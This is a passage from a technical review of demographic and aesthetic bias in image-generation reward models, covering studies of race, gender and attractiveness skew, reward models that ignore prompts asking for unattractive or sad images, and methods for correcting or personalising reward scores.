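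The gender results have a separate problem. Eight of the 15 occupation prompts contain a slot for "her" or "his", as in a chef cooking in "her" kitchen, and the supplement doesn't explain how the team filled it in the supposedly neutral versions. A gendered pronoun there would affect how often women became men, but probably not how often people changed race.

ReNO was also a harsh test, because the team ran twice as many steps as Eyring and colleagues and used one reward model at a time instead of several. One-step generators may also have biases that their slower originals lack. However, Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two multi-step generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. Demographic shifts therefore also occur in ordinary reward training, but this experiment doesn't establish that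 people become White.

### Whether matching real frequencies is bias

If most nurses are women, a model that scores women's faces higher for "a photo of a nurse" could simply be accurate. This argument is strongest for CausalFace, where the picture shows only a face. Someone guessing which of two strangers, a man and a woman, is a nurse would more likely be right if they chose the woman, and an alignment score could reasonably use the same evidence.

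But if a picture shows a man in a nurse's uniform caring for a patient, he fully matches the prompt, and the share of men in nursing adds no information. An accurate model's gender gap should therefore disappear when the picture shows the job clearly. In SocialCounterfactuals, which has such pictures, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Optimisation also doesn't reproduce real frequencies. Suppose 85% of nurses are women and the generator already draws them in that proportion. The reward model then adds a bonus to women's scores that matches the same frequency, ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the trained generator draws women with odds of

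(0.85/0.15) × e^1.73 = 32 to 1

or 97% of the time. The frequency has counted twice, once in the generator and once in the reward.

Real frequencies can't explain all the results either. Men's faces scored higher for some jobs that women mostly do, and no statistic would justify ranking White people first for both "honest" and "dishonest". The comparison also used US figures, which may be wrong for a user who wants a picture of a hospital in another country.

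The objection does show that an equal split is not always the right target. Someone illustrating a report on the US workforce may want the actual proportions. But a proportion is a property of a set of images, and R(I, p) scores one image at a time. A developer who wants 15% of the nurses to be men has to control the proportion across the whole set, because lowering the score of every male nurse won't produce it.

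### From annotators' choices to videos

The audit by Magid and colleagues doesn't show where the biases come from. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced these biases from annotators' choices through image reward models to video generators. They studied seven ethnic groups and 42 everyday actions, such as baking, fishing and reading. They measured skew against an equal split, which they don't present as a claim about who bakes or fishes in real life.

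The team selected image pairs from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic that showed a man in one image and a woman in the other. In HPDv2, annotators preferred the image of the man more often for 18 of 26 actions. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the image of the woman more often for 11 of 18. Both results are fairly weak. If each action were equally likely to favor the man or the woman, a split at least as uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic.

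The paper also reports a "strong preference" for White people, citing 43% for HPDv2 and 40% for Pick-a-Pic. These figures are shares of the data, not the rates at which White people won comparisons. If White people appeared in 43% of the images that HPDv2's annotators saw, the figure would be 43% even if the annotators had no preference.

The team used FLUX to generate 100 images for each combination of action, ethnicity and gender. They then used the reward models to score the images against a prompt that left out the gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies", and subtracted the average standardised score for women from the average for men.

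HPSv2.0, which was trained from CLIP on HPDv2, scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, whereas CLIP itself scored women 0.07 higher. This is good evidence that the preference training introduced the gap. PickScore and HPSv2.1 slightly favoured women, but their gaps did not differ significantly from CLIP's, so the evidence that PickScore inherited a preference from Pick-a-Pic is much weaker.

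The team then trained copies of a video generator, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, with each reward model, using the reward's gradient on the video frames. The paper's gender measure is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The last column of the table converts it into the share of men.

| Reward model | Score gap on images (men minus women) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
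| None (starting generator) | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the clearest test of cause and effect. The team made 2.94 million pairs of generated images, each with a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. It trained one reward model with every man marked as the winner and another with every woman. Only the labels on these pairs differed, but one video generator showed 98% men and the other 65%.

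The size of the score gap did not predict how much the videos changed. HPSv2.1 scored women only 0.10 higher, yet it changed the videos more than the model that scored women 0.74 higher. An auditor who measured only the scores might have dismissed HPSv2.1's gap as harmless, so the optimisation test is necessary even when score gaps are small.

Training also made the people in the videos more consistent from frame to frame. The share of videos that kept the same apparent gender in every sampled frame rose from 88.5% before training to 98.3% after training with HPSv2.0. This is a technical improvement, but it also removes flickering that might have made a stereotyped video look artificial.

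The results for ethnicity are harder to interpret. The paper defines its measure as a group's share minus one-seventh, so no group can score below −0.14, yet the published values go down to −0.43. The values would make sense if the team instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared at all. On that reading, training changed the share of White people little, from 89% in the original videos to 87% with HPSv2.0, 88% with PickScore and 93% with HPSv2.1. The reported drop in White overrepresentation under HPSv2.0, from 0.64 to 0.37, would then come mostly from a change in the number subtracted. The changes in the paper's separate measure of diversity were not statistically significant.

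Cai and colleagues also ranked the groups differently from Magid and colleagues. They converted HPSv2.0's scores into shares that add up to 100%, and White people got the lowest share of the seven groups, about 10%, while Middle Eastern people got the highest, about 17%. The two studies used different images and prompts, and Magid and colleagues don't state which version of HPS they tested. FLUX may also draw more striking pictures when a prompt names a less common group. Whatever the reason for the difference, HPS may not put White people first on every set of images.

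The effect on gender can also depend on the other rewards used in training. T2V-Turbo, an existing video generator that also started from VideoCrafter-2, was trained with HPSv2.1 and two video models as rewards. The share of men in its videos rose from 88% to 92%, whereas HPSv2.1 alone lowered it from 90% to 61% in the team's own experiment.

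## Testing a reward model for bias towards beauty and cheerfulness

Most of the tests for racial and gender bias used prompts that didn't ask for any particular kind of person. A reward model can also favour one kind of picture when the user has explicitly asked for another. To test for this, auditors use prompts that ask for something ugly or sad and check whether the model gives a higher score to an image that matches the prompt or to a more pleasing one that doesn't.

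Suppose a reward model scores two images, one of a smiling doctor and one of a tired doctor. For the prompt "a doctor working at the hospital", it gives the smiling doctor 8 and the tired doctor 6. For "an exhausted doctor in a dim corridor", it gives them 7.5 and 7. The gap narrows from 2 points to 0.5, so the request clearly affects the scores, but a system that maximises the score would still produce the smiling doctor. If the gap had stayed at 2, the model might simply have been insensitive to the change in prompt.

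### Prompts for unattractive pictures

*Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Position*, started with 300 captions from COCO. For each caption, the researchers randomly chose two to four aspects of image quality, such as lighting, clarity, colour or emotion. They took these from VisionReward, a reward model whose labelling guidelines describe what counts as bad in each aspect. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, then combined the caption and the descriptions of bad quality into a prompt. One prompt was for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza.

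Each of ten generators made one image from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. The reward models scored both images against the altered prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B also judged which image matched that prompt better, and the team used its answers, excluding ties, as the ground truth.

The table shows how often each model agreed with Qwen. The last column gives the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 even if one answer is right much more often than the other.

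| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L, no preference training | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L, no preference training | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-Chat, a second judge | 85.3% | |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS, the first version | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

HPSv3, the newest of these preference models and the most accurate on its own test of human choices, chose the wrong image more than half the time. PickScore did much better and agreed with Qwen about as often as GPT-5-Chat did. However, the team counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as choices of the original image, which lowered its agreement rate somewhat.

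### Emotions

Emotion can be tested more precisely because an editing model can change a person's expression while leaving most of the picture unchanged. The team's conference poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), gives HPSv3's scores for four versions of one face: 14.6 for happy, 12.8 for sad, 11.4 for angry and 10.6 for frightened. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, the 3.2-point gap between the happy and angry versions predicts that 96% of people would choose the happy one.

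The team also tested whether the models pick the right image when the prompt asks for a negative emotion.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy image higher 81% of the time. ImageReward, which was trained from BLIP, performed close to chance on anger and fear. One reason may be that its annotators were instructed to count psychological discomfort as harm.

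### Paintings and photographs

Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even though the prompt for the Matisse specified Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start. Three less famous works scored between −4.28 and −1.25. For comparison, ordinary images from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98. In a larger test of about 10,000 artworks, some reward models scored the art below images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

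These comparisons are weaker evidence than the tests with matched prompts. Preference scores aren't comparable across prompts, so scores of 1.73 for a Matisse and 12.1 for a picture of a kitchen don't show a bias against the Matisse. A better test would score the Matisse and a conventional beach scene against the same request for Fauvism. These reward models were also trained on few paintings. Guo and colleagues accept this but argue that the reason for the low scores doesn't matter to someone who wants a Fauvist picture, because low scores will make a generator less likely to produce one. That is a fair point, but the scores may reflect the lack of paintings in training, which makes them poor evidence of a bias towards beauty and cheerfulness.

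The team also collected 2,928 real photographs that deliberately use effects such as blur. The poster shows four of them, with scores between −8.64 and −6.37, and labels these as ImageReward scores. Most ImageReward scores lie between −2 and 2, so the label may be wrong.

### Generators trained on preference scores

To test whether the bias carries over to generators, Guo and colleagues scored both images in each pair against the original caption. If a generator follows the altered prompt, its second image should look conventionally worse and score much lower. The table gives average HPSv3 scores. The averages for the original captions were calculated from the published differences.

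| Generator | Additional training | Original caption | Altered prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None added | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None added | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Same | GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Same | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
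| Nano Banana | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev fine-tuned with DanceGRPO, using rewards that included a CLIP score meant to make the images follow the prompt. When prompted for an unattractive picture, DanceFlux still produced images that scored higher than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary ones. In about 64% of pairs, Qwen rated DanceFlux's image from the altered prompt as fitting that prompt no better than its image from the original prompt.

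Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore roughly halved the drop, while training it on GenEval changed little. PickScore training had looked fairly harmless in the Flow-GRPO experiments, where automatic measures of quality went up. Those measures use ordinary prompts, so they couldn't show that the generator had become worse at following unusual ones.

The poster describes a similar comparison with prompts for political art, such as an anti-war picture of a kneeling soldier under a blood-red sky. DanceFlux's images were polished but lost much of the criticism, while Flux Krea's kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 pairs with a reported result. This is not very surprising, since DanceFlux learned from HPSv2.1, an earlier model in the same series.

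### Whether preference training is the cause

Guo and colleagues argue that models of this size can understand the altered prompts, because CLIP-L and BLIP-L usually pick the right image without any preference training. Several preference models still give a lower score to the image that follows the prompt. The team concludes that preference training, rather than a lack of understanding, causes the failure.

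The first premise is best supported for ImageReward, which starts from BLIP and scores 76.2%, down from BLIP-L's 96.5%. It is less secure for HPSv3, because the team didn't report a test of its backbone, Qwen2-VL-7B, without preference training. Qwen2-VL-7B is much larger than CLIP or BLIP and can probably interpret the prompts too, but HPSv3's training could have made it less sensitive to prompts in general, as well as biasing it towards pretty pictures. The size of HPSv3's gap under each prompt would help separate these effects, as in the example of the two doctors.

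PickScore and HPSv2.1 both start from CLIP and were both trained on human choices, yet one scored 85.1% and the other 56.5%, so preference training alone can't explain the results. The difference probably comes from how the teams collected the choices. For example, PickScore's annotators judged images for their own prompts, while HPSv2.1's put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt. HPSv3's filtering of disagreements may also matter. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one part of the process at a time.

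Flux Krea's results suggest the same thing. It was also trained on preferences, but it followed the altered prompts better than FLUX.1-dev did. However, it started from a different, less processed version of the generator, which may explain some of the difference.

Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the altered prompts and then judged which images matched them, so its idea of "flat lighting" affects both the prompts and the labels. To check its judgments, 18 people labelled 40 images in total, and Qwen agreed with their average answer 92.3% of the time, excluding ties. The team had removed images that might upset the participants, so this check is weak evidence about prompts for fear or grief. Even if Qwen were wrong on 7.7% of the pairs and every error had counted against HPSv3, HPSv3's true accuracy would be 46%, which is still below chance.

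**Uneven classes.** The image made from the altered prompt is nearly always the right answer. The paper also reports each model's F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the obedient images the model found, and how often it was right when it picked one. From accuracy a and F1 score F, the share of all pairs in which a model correctly picked the obedient image is

F(1 − a) / (2(1 − F))

For CLIP-L, with a = 0.913 and F = 0.954, this gives 0.90. The obedient image must therefore be right in at least about 90% of pairs, and a program that always chose it would do about as well as CLIP-L. (BLIP-L's two published figures don't fit with this, so one of them may be a misprint.)

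High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model scores images by how well they match the prompt, because the model might simply give blurry pictures higher scores. CLIP-L's AUROC of 0.810 is better evidence, because always giving the same answer would score only 0.5. The imbalance does not explain HPSv3's poor result, though. When the image that followed the prompt was the right choice, HPSv3 picked it only about 40% of the time, so it usually scored the conventional image higher.

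The evidence supports the conclusion that some ways of collecting preferences produce a reward model that scores conventionally beautiful images higher even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. This is narrower than the team's conclusion. HPSv3 is the clearest case, and PickScore is a milder one.

### How attractive faces affect people's judgements

Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the annotators themselves have this bias. Mannering and colleagues did so for one kind of beauty, attractive faces.

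The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were real photographs of celebrities, but the researchers told participants beforehand that all of them were AI-generated. One group ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

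The main analysis compares only the real photographs, because a real photograph can't have the faults of a generated one. Participants tended to rank higher the face they found more attractive, both when the instructions mentioned aesthetics (p = 0.0006) and when they mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018). If they were judging fidelity alone, attractiveness should make little difference.

The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). This test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.056, so the benefit of the fidelity wording needs confirmation in a larger study. People who took longer also showed less bias, but that result could easily be due to chance.

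Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it more attractive to be consistent. Using ratings from a separate group would avoid this problem.

### A simulated leaderboard

The team then used the participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, one using real photographs and the other generated faces. From each set of four, it took the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one. The selected real faces had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the generated ones 67.9. Both competitors started with an Elo score of 1500, and the team ran 10,000 simulations with the comparisons in random order.

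The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. When the team reversed the selection and used the more attractive real faces (63.5) and the less attractive generated ones (53.7), the real faces led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was much smaller this time, which partly explains the smaller lead. A straight line through the two results would give about 3 Elo points per point of attractiveness, and a lead of about 19 points for the generated faces if both were equally attractive.

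The 124 points don't estimate the error in a real leaderboard, because the simulation deliberately uses extreme pairs and selects them with ratings that the earlier rankings may have influenced. Most leaderboard prompts also don't ask for a portrait. If 10% of them did, and one generator won 67% of those votes because its faces were more attractive but was otherwise equal to the other, it would win 51.7% of all votes and lead by about 12 points. That is still more than the three points between the top two generators in the September 2026 Arena scores.

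### Attractiveness in the scores

Reward models trained on such choices may learn the same bias. To test this, Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". They made four versions of each photograph per feature, or 16,000 images in total. They then scored every image with the prompt "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score.

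| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

"Attractive" wasn't among the five strongest features for plain CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, so the pattern more likely comes from preference training than from a general fault in CLIP. Other strong correlations suggest which traits the models treat as attractive. HPSv2.1's scores correlated with "chubby" at −0.58, and PickScore's correlated with "young" at 0.56.

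More detailed captions, which a language model wrote for each picture, usually reduced the correlation with attractiveness, but only ImageReward had no remaining bias. The team suggests this is because ImageReward's instructions to annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste. That explanation would fit the user study, but ImageReward also has a different backbone from the others, and its annotators had to describe and rate each image before ranking it.

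Editing an image to make a person more attractive can also change other features, such as age, make-up or sharpness. The team therefore tested HPSv3, whose training included real photographs, on two collections of unedited portraits. In both, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness ratings. This means attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scores (0.35²), but it was the best predictor in a statistical model with all the labelled features.

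This bias can affect comparisons of generators. In one example, the team asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) for an attractive face and GPT-Image-2 (2026) for an unattractive face with the same structure. Stable Diffusion's picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, but PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored it higher than GPT-Image-2's.

### When a user asks for an unattractive face

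A correlation doesn't show what happens when a system searches for a high score. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, the method that adjusts the starting noise, with HPSv2.1 as the only reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They made 5,000 images with each of three generators, then used a separate network trained on people's ratings of real photographs to score attractiveness from 0 to 1.

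PixArt-α initially generated unattractive faces, as the prompt asked, but 20 steps of optimisation raised their average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1's score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 at the same time, so it scored the attractive faces as a better match for a prompt that asked for an unattractive one. With SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose less, from 0.49 to 0.69.

In a smaller test with PixArt-α, the team ran 50 steps on 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, an attractive face or just a face. All three groups became more attractive. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

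The network that measured attractiveness agreed with people's labels on 81% of held-out photographs, and it might score smoother skin or fewer visible faults as beauty. Such errors could explain part of the increase, but are unlikely to explain the whole change from 0.15 to 0.87. The lack of a run with plain CLIP as the reward is a more important gap. CLIP interprets sentences imprecisely and might confuse "unattractive" with "attractive", in which case part of the failure would come from the CLIP backbone.

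Attractiveness also rose over three rounds of training in both of the team's fine-tuning experiments. When the team trained the small face generator on PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White, according to a classifier's labels. This adds some evidence from ordinary reward training to Magid and colleagues' results with ReNO.

### Whether majority taste should decide

Developers have a reasonable case for rewarding beauty. Most people who ask for a portrait want an attractive one, and most consider a blurry photograph a failure. A default has to favour something, and one that most users like will disappoint the fewest. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's image team, describes a portrait reward that deliberately optimises facial attractiveness, along with realistic skin and hair. The team considers general aesthetic training insufficient for pictures of people.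 If developers are right to reward beauty, the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found are partly a sign that the reward models work.

Guo and colleagues reply that, among the aspects they tested, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical defect. The others, such as brightness, realism and emotion, are choices of style. Even blur can suggest movement or convey a mood, and an image editor that didn't let users blur a picture would seem absurd. They also argue that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience to the majority's, particularly because many people use these tools for the control they offer.

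Separating defaults from requests resolves much of this disagreement. The case for majority taste applies when a prompt leaves the mood open, but it gives no reason to show a smiling doctor to someone who asked for an exhausted one. Ignoring that request doesn't benefit the majority either, provided that a generator can produce both kinds of image. Nano Banana's results suggest that this is possible. Its ordinary images scored about as high as FLUX.1-dev's, and its images for the altered prompts scored far lower than those of any other generator in the test.

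The developers' case is stronger if training a generator to obey unusual requests makes it worse at ordinary ones, for example if a generator that learns to make blurry images on request also makes more of them by accident. Nano Banana's results don't rule this out for smaller models. Developers may also not notice when training makes a generator worse at unusual requests. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for something unattractive, and training raises the share of satisfied users from 60% to 65% on the other prompts but lowers it from 60% to 20% on these. Average satisfaction across all prompts would still rise from 60% to 64.1%.

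A longer-term argument is that majority taste changes and a fixed reward model can't change with it. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper, compares aesthetic rewards to the Salon, the official Paris exhibition whose jury rejected many painters later generations admired. The comparison supports keeping unusual styles possible. However, the paper also argues that styles grow out of particular materials, technologies and ideas, so removing the reward would not by itself produce a new Impressionism.

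In their poster, Guo and colleagues go further and predict a feedback loop in which users get used to polished images and come to prefer them, and their votes then train the next reward model. This is plausible, but they present no measurements of it. Testing it would require following the same users' preferences over time.

A preference model that fails the test by Guo and colleagues could still be acceptable if another reward in the training favours images that follow the prompt. Ban and colleagues pair their preference reward with a faithfulness reward because the first doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* also treats matching the prompt as the most basic requirement and puts the reward for it before those for aesthetics and portraits. But the second reward has to recognise the mood and style that the user requested, and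 it has to have enough weight to overcome the preference for beauty. DanceFlux also had a second reward, but it still made attractive pictures when prompted for ugly ones.

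## Correcting a reward model's value judgements

A second reward can offset a preference model's bias without removing it. To remove the bias, developers can change how they collect people's choices, adjust the trained model's scores, or stop applying one standard to everyone.

### Changing the questions and the annotators

Mannering and colleagues found that the wording of instructions changes the bias towards attractive faces, and they consider this finding more durable than the score correction they also propose. They suggest studying ImageReward's annotation procedure and experimenting with time limits. Slower participants seemed to show less bias, so a minimum time would make more sense than a maximum.

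Rewording the question is easy before data collection, but it can't correct the millions of existing choices. It also changes what the model can learn. If annotators judge only fidelity, the model can learn to reject misshapen hands, but not to predict which of two flawless images people would like more. The team that compared the two wordings didn't train reward models on the answers, so the effect on a model's scores is still unknown.

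Developers can also choose different annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in human feedback, recommends an annotator pool that reflects the diversity of the system's users. If the team knows who made each choice, it can partly correct an unbalanced pool by weighting the choices. Suppose half of the users are over 40 but only 11% of the annotators are. Each older annotator's choices then need a weight of 0.50/0.11 = 4.5, and each younger annotator's need 0.50/0.89 = 0.56. Weighting reduces precision, and in this example the weighted data are only as informative as a balanced sample about 39% as large.

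A representative pool of annotators changes which group's preferences form the majority, but a system that maximises the score will still give everyone what that majority prefers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. It also cites work that treats the method of combining votes as a value judgement rather than a neutral step.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

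Some current methods deliberately remove minority choices. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) distinguishes labelling errors from "valid but niche preferences", yet its training method suppresses both, because it targets any choice that the model predicts inconsistently or with low confidence during training. This reduces the influence of careless clicks, but a choice can also be hard to predict because few people share the taste behind it.

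Even a model that predicts a range of opinions can miss the unusual ones. *Z-Reward* (2026) trains an image reward model on the distribution of annotators' scores, but first drops the highest and lowest score for each image. If five people give the tired doctor scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5, the training data include only three 2s and leave out the score from the person who loved the picture.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the split by training several reward functions. For every pair of answers, the share of functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. With ten functions and a 60/40 split, six would score the smiling doctor higher and four the tired one. The method needs several judgements per pair, but not the annotators' identities or predefined groups. Halpern and colleagues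 prove that a small set of functions can represent diverse preferences accurately. They developed the method for AI responses in general, not specifically for images.

A developer still has to decide which function to use for which person. If the system picks one at random for each request, so that 40% of its images show the tired doctor, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users get the doctor they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone gets the smiling one. Showing each user one image of each kind avoids this problem.

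Predicting disagreement can help a system decide when to offer such a choice. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that outputs a distribution of scores. For text responses rated by several people, the predicted distribution had multiple peaks more often when the raters disagreed more. An image system could show two different pictures when the distribution has two peaks, and one picture otherwise. A system that only maximises the distribution's average would not use this information.

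### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also correct existing reward models without retraining them. Their aim is for a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. The corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where S is the original score and A is the attractiveness of the face, as estimated by a separate network. A negative β₀ lowers the scores of attractive faces, and β₁ shifts all scores equally.

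For example, suppose two images both score 9.0, and the invented coefficients are β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 1. If the first image has an attractiveness of 0.8 and the second 0.2, their corrected scores are 9.0 − 1.6 + 1 = 8.4 and 9.0 − 0.4 + 1 = 9.6. The second image now ranks higher because the correction assumes that the face's attractiveness contributed less to its original score.

To find the real coefficients, the team minimises the loss

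L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero only if they are independent, whereas a correlation can be zero even when the two are related, for example if very attractive and very unattractive faces both score low. The team set λ to eight times the variance of the scores.

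The test used 10,000 images from each of five generators, made from prompts that described faces but didn't mention attractiveness. For each generator and reward model, the team fitted the coefficients on 1,000 images and measured the result on the other 9,000. The table shows the correlation between attractiveness and score for two of the four reward models.

| Generator | HPSv3 before | HPSv3 after | PickScore before | PickScore after |
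|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The average correlation over all 20 combinations fell from 0.22 to 0.05. The scores didn't have to change much, because even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only 11% of their variation. But the team didn't train a generator with the corrected scores or check whether they still predict people's choices. A generator in training could exploit the correction itself, raising its corrected score by changing details that fool the attractiveness network.

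Fitting the correction separately for each generator also makes it unsuitable for a leaderboard. Since β₁ has no effect on the mutual information, the loss is lowest when β₁ cancels the average change. Each generator therefore keeps its average score, including any lead that comes from attractive faces. To remove that lead, a developer has to use the same coefficients for all the generators. With β₀ = −2, a generator whose faces are 0.3 more attractive on average would then lose 0.6 points of its lead.

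Mannering and colleagues call the correction "only a partial remedy" because it inherits the biases of the attractiveness network. If the network rates younger women as more attractive, for instance, the correction lowers their scores most. The correction could also raise the scores of deformed faces if the network treats a flaw such as a crooked eye as unattractive.

### Removing demographic directions

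*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, makes its correction before the reward model calculates a score. The correction applies to reward models based on CLIP, whose image features also contain information about a person's apparent race and gender.

The method first trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute such as apparent gender from a weighted sum of the features. The weights define a direction u in the feature space. If u has length 1, the program replaces every image's feature vector f with

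f′ = f − (f · u)u

This is an orthogonal projection, which removes the part of f that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the features have only two numbers and u is (1, 0). An image of a male doctor has the features (0.6, 0.8) and one of a female doctor (−0.6, 0.8). If the prompt "a doctor" has the text vector (0.1, 0.9), the dot product is 0.78 for the man and 0.66 for the woman. After the projection, both images have the features (0, 0.8) and score 0.72.

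Developers need demographic labels to train the probe, but not to train the generator. The filter works with DPO-style training on pairs of images and GRPO-style training on groups. In experiments with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, it restored most of the race and gender entropy that preference training had removed, while preserving the match with the prompt and the quality measured by other reward models.

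Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups. For two groups it is 1 bit at a 50/50 split, 0.88 bits at 70/30 and 0.47 bits at 90/10. If training moved a generator from 50/50 to 90/10 and the filter brought it back to 70/30, the filter would have restored 78% of the lost entropy, so restoring "most" of it can still leave a clear imbalance. The baseline is also the generator before preference training, which may already have drawn few female doctors.

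### Where corrected scores still fail

Both corrections can fail when the prompt asks for the attribute. In the two-number example, suppose "a female doctor" has the text vector (−0.5, 0.8). Before the projection, the woman correctly scores higher than the man, 0.94 to 0.34. Afterwards both score 0.64, so the scores no longer show which image follows the prompt.

A developer could have a language model identify prompts that request the attribute, then switch off the correction for those prompts, much as the Arena recipe applies its constraint reward only to strict prompts. But many prompts, such as those for a fashion model or a medieval Japanese court, imply an attribute without naming it. Switching off the correction also brings back the original bias, which in HPSv2.1 outweighed even a request for an unattractive face. Prompts that request the attribute therefore need another reward that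 checks whether the image matches the request.

Removing one attribute from a reward model's score can also leave a preference for a related attribute. Suppose a model scores only youth, and youth has a correlation of 0.6 with attractiveness. If both are standardized, subtracting 0.6 times attractiveness makes the score uncorrelated with attractiveness, but lowers its correlation with youth only from 1 to 0.8. This matters for PickScore, whose scores rose almost as strongly with youth as with attractiveness. Projection has a similar limit. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and hair, clothes and make-up may still indicate gender in nonlinear ways.

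Correcting a score also requires a definition of neutral. Mannering and colleagues define it as independence from attractiveness, while *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* uses features without demographic directions. Neither definition guarantees an equal split, realistic proportions or equal treatment at a strict cutoff. Independence can also hide a real fault. If a generator draws old people's hands badly, an accurate quality score should be lower for those images, and forcing the averages to match across ages would reward the bad hands.

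Taylor and colleagues recommend moving from universal measures of beauty to more descriptive and pluralistic evaluation. A descriptive tool might label a picture as dim, blurred and realistic, and leave the user to decide whether that is good. This works well for a person searching through images, but a training algorithm still needs a signal for which images to favour.

### Fitting the score to one user

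If no single standard suits everyone, a reward model can take the user as an additional input. *Personalize at Test Time* describes a simple version called PAT. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, reduced these to 50 dimensions. A shared network scores each image on all 50. The only personal part is a list of 50 weights, and the user's reward is

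r = (G + b) · s

where s contains the image's 50 scores, G the weights shared by everyone and b this user's deviations from them. The program fits the weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a penalty keeps b small when there are few choices to learn from.

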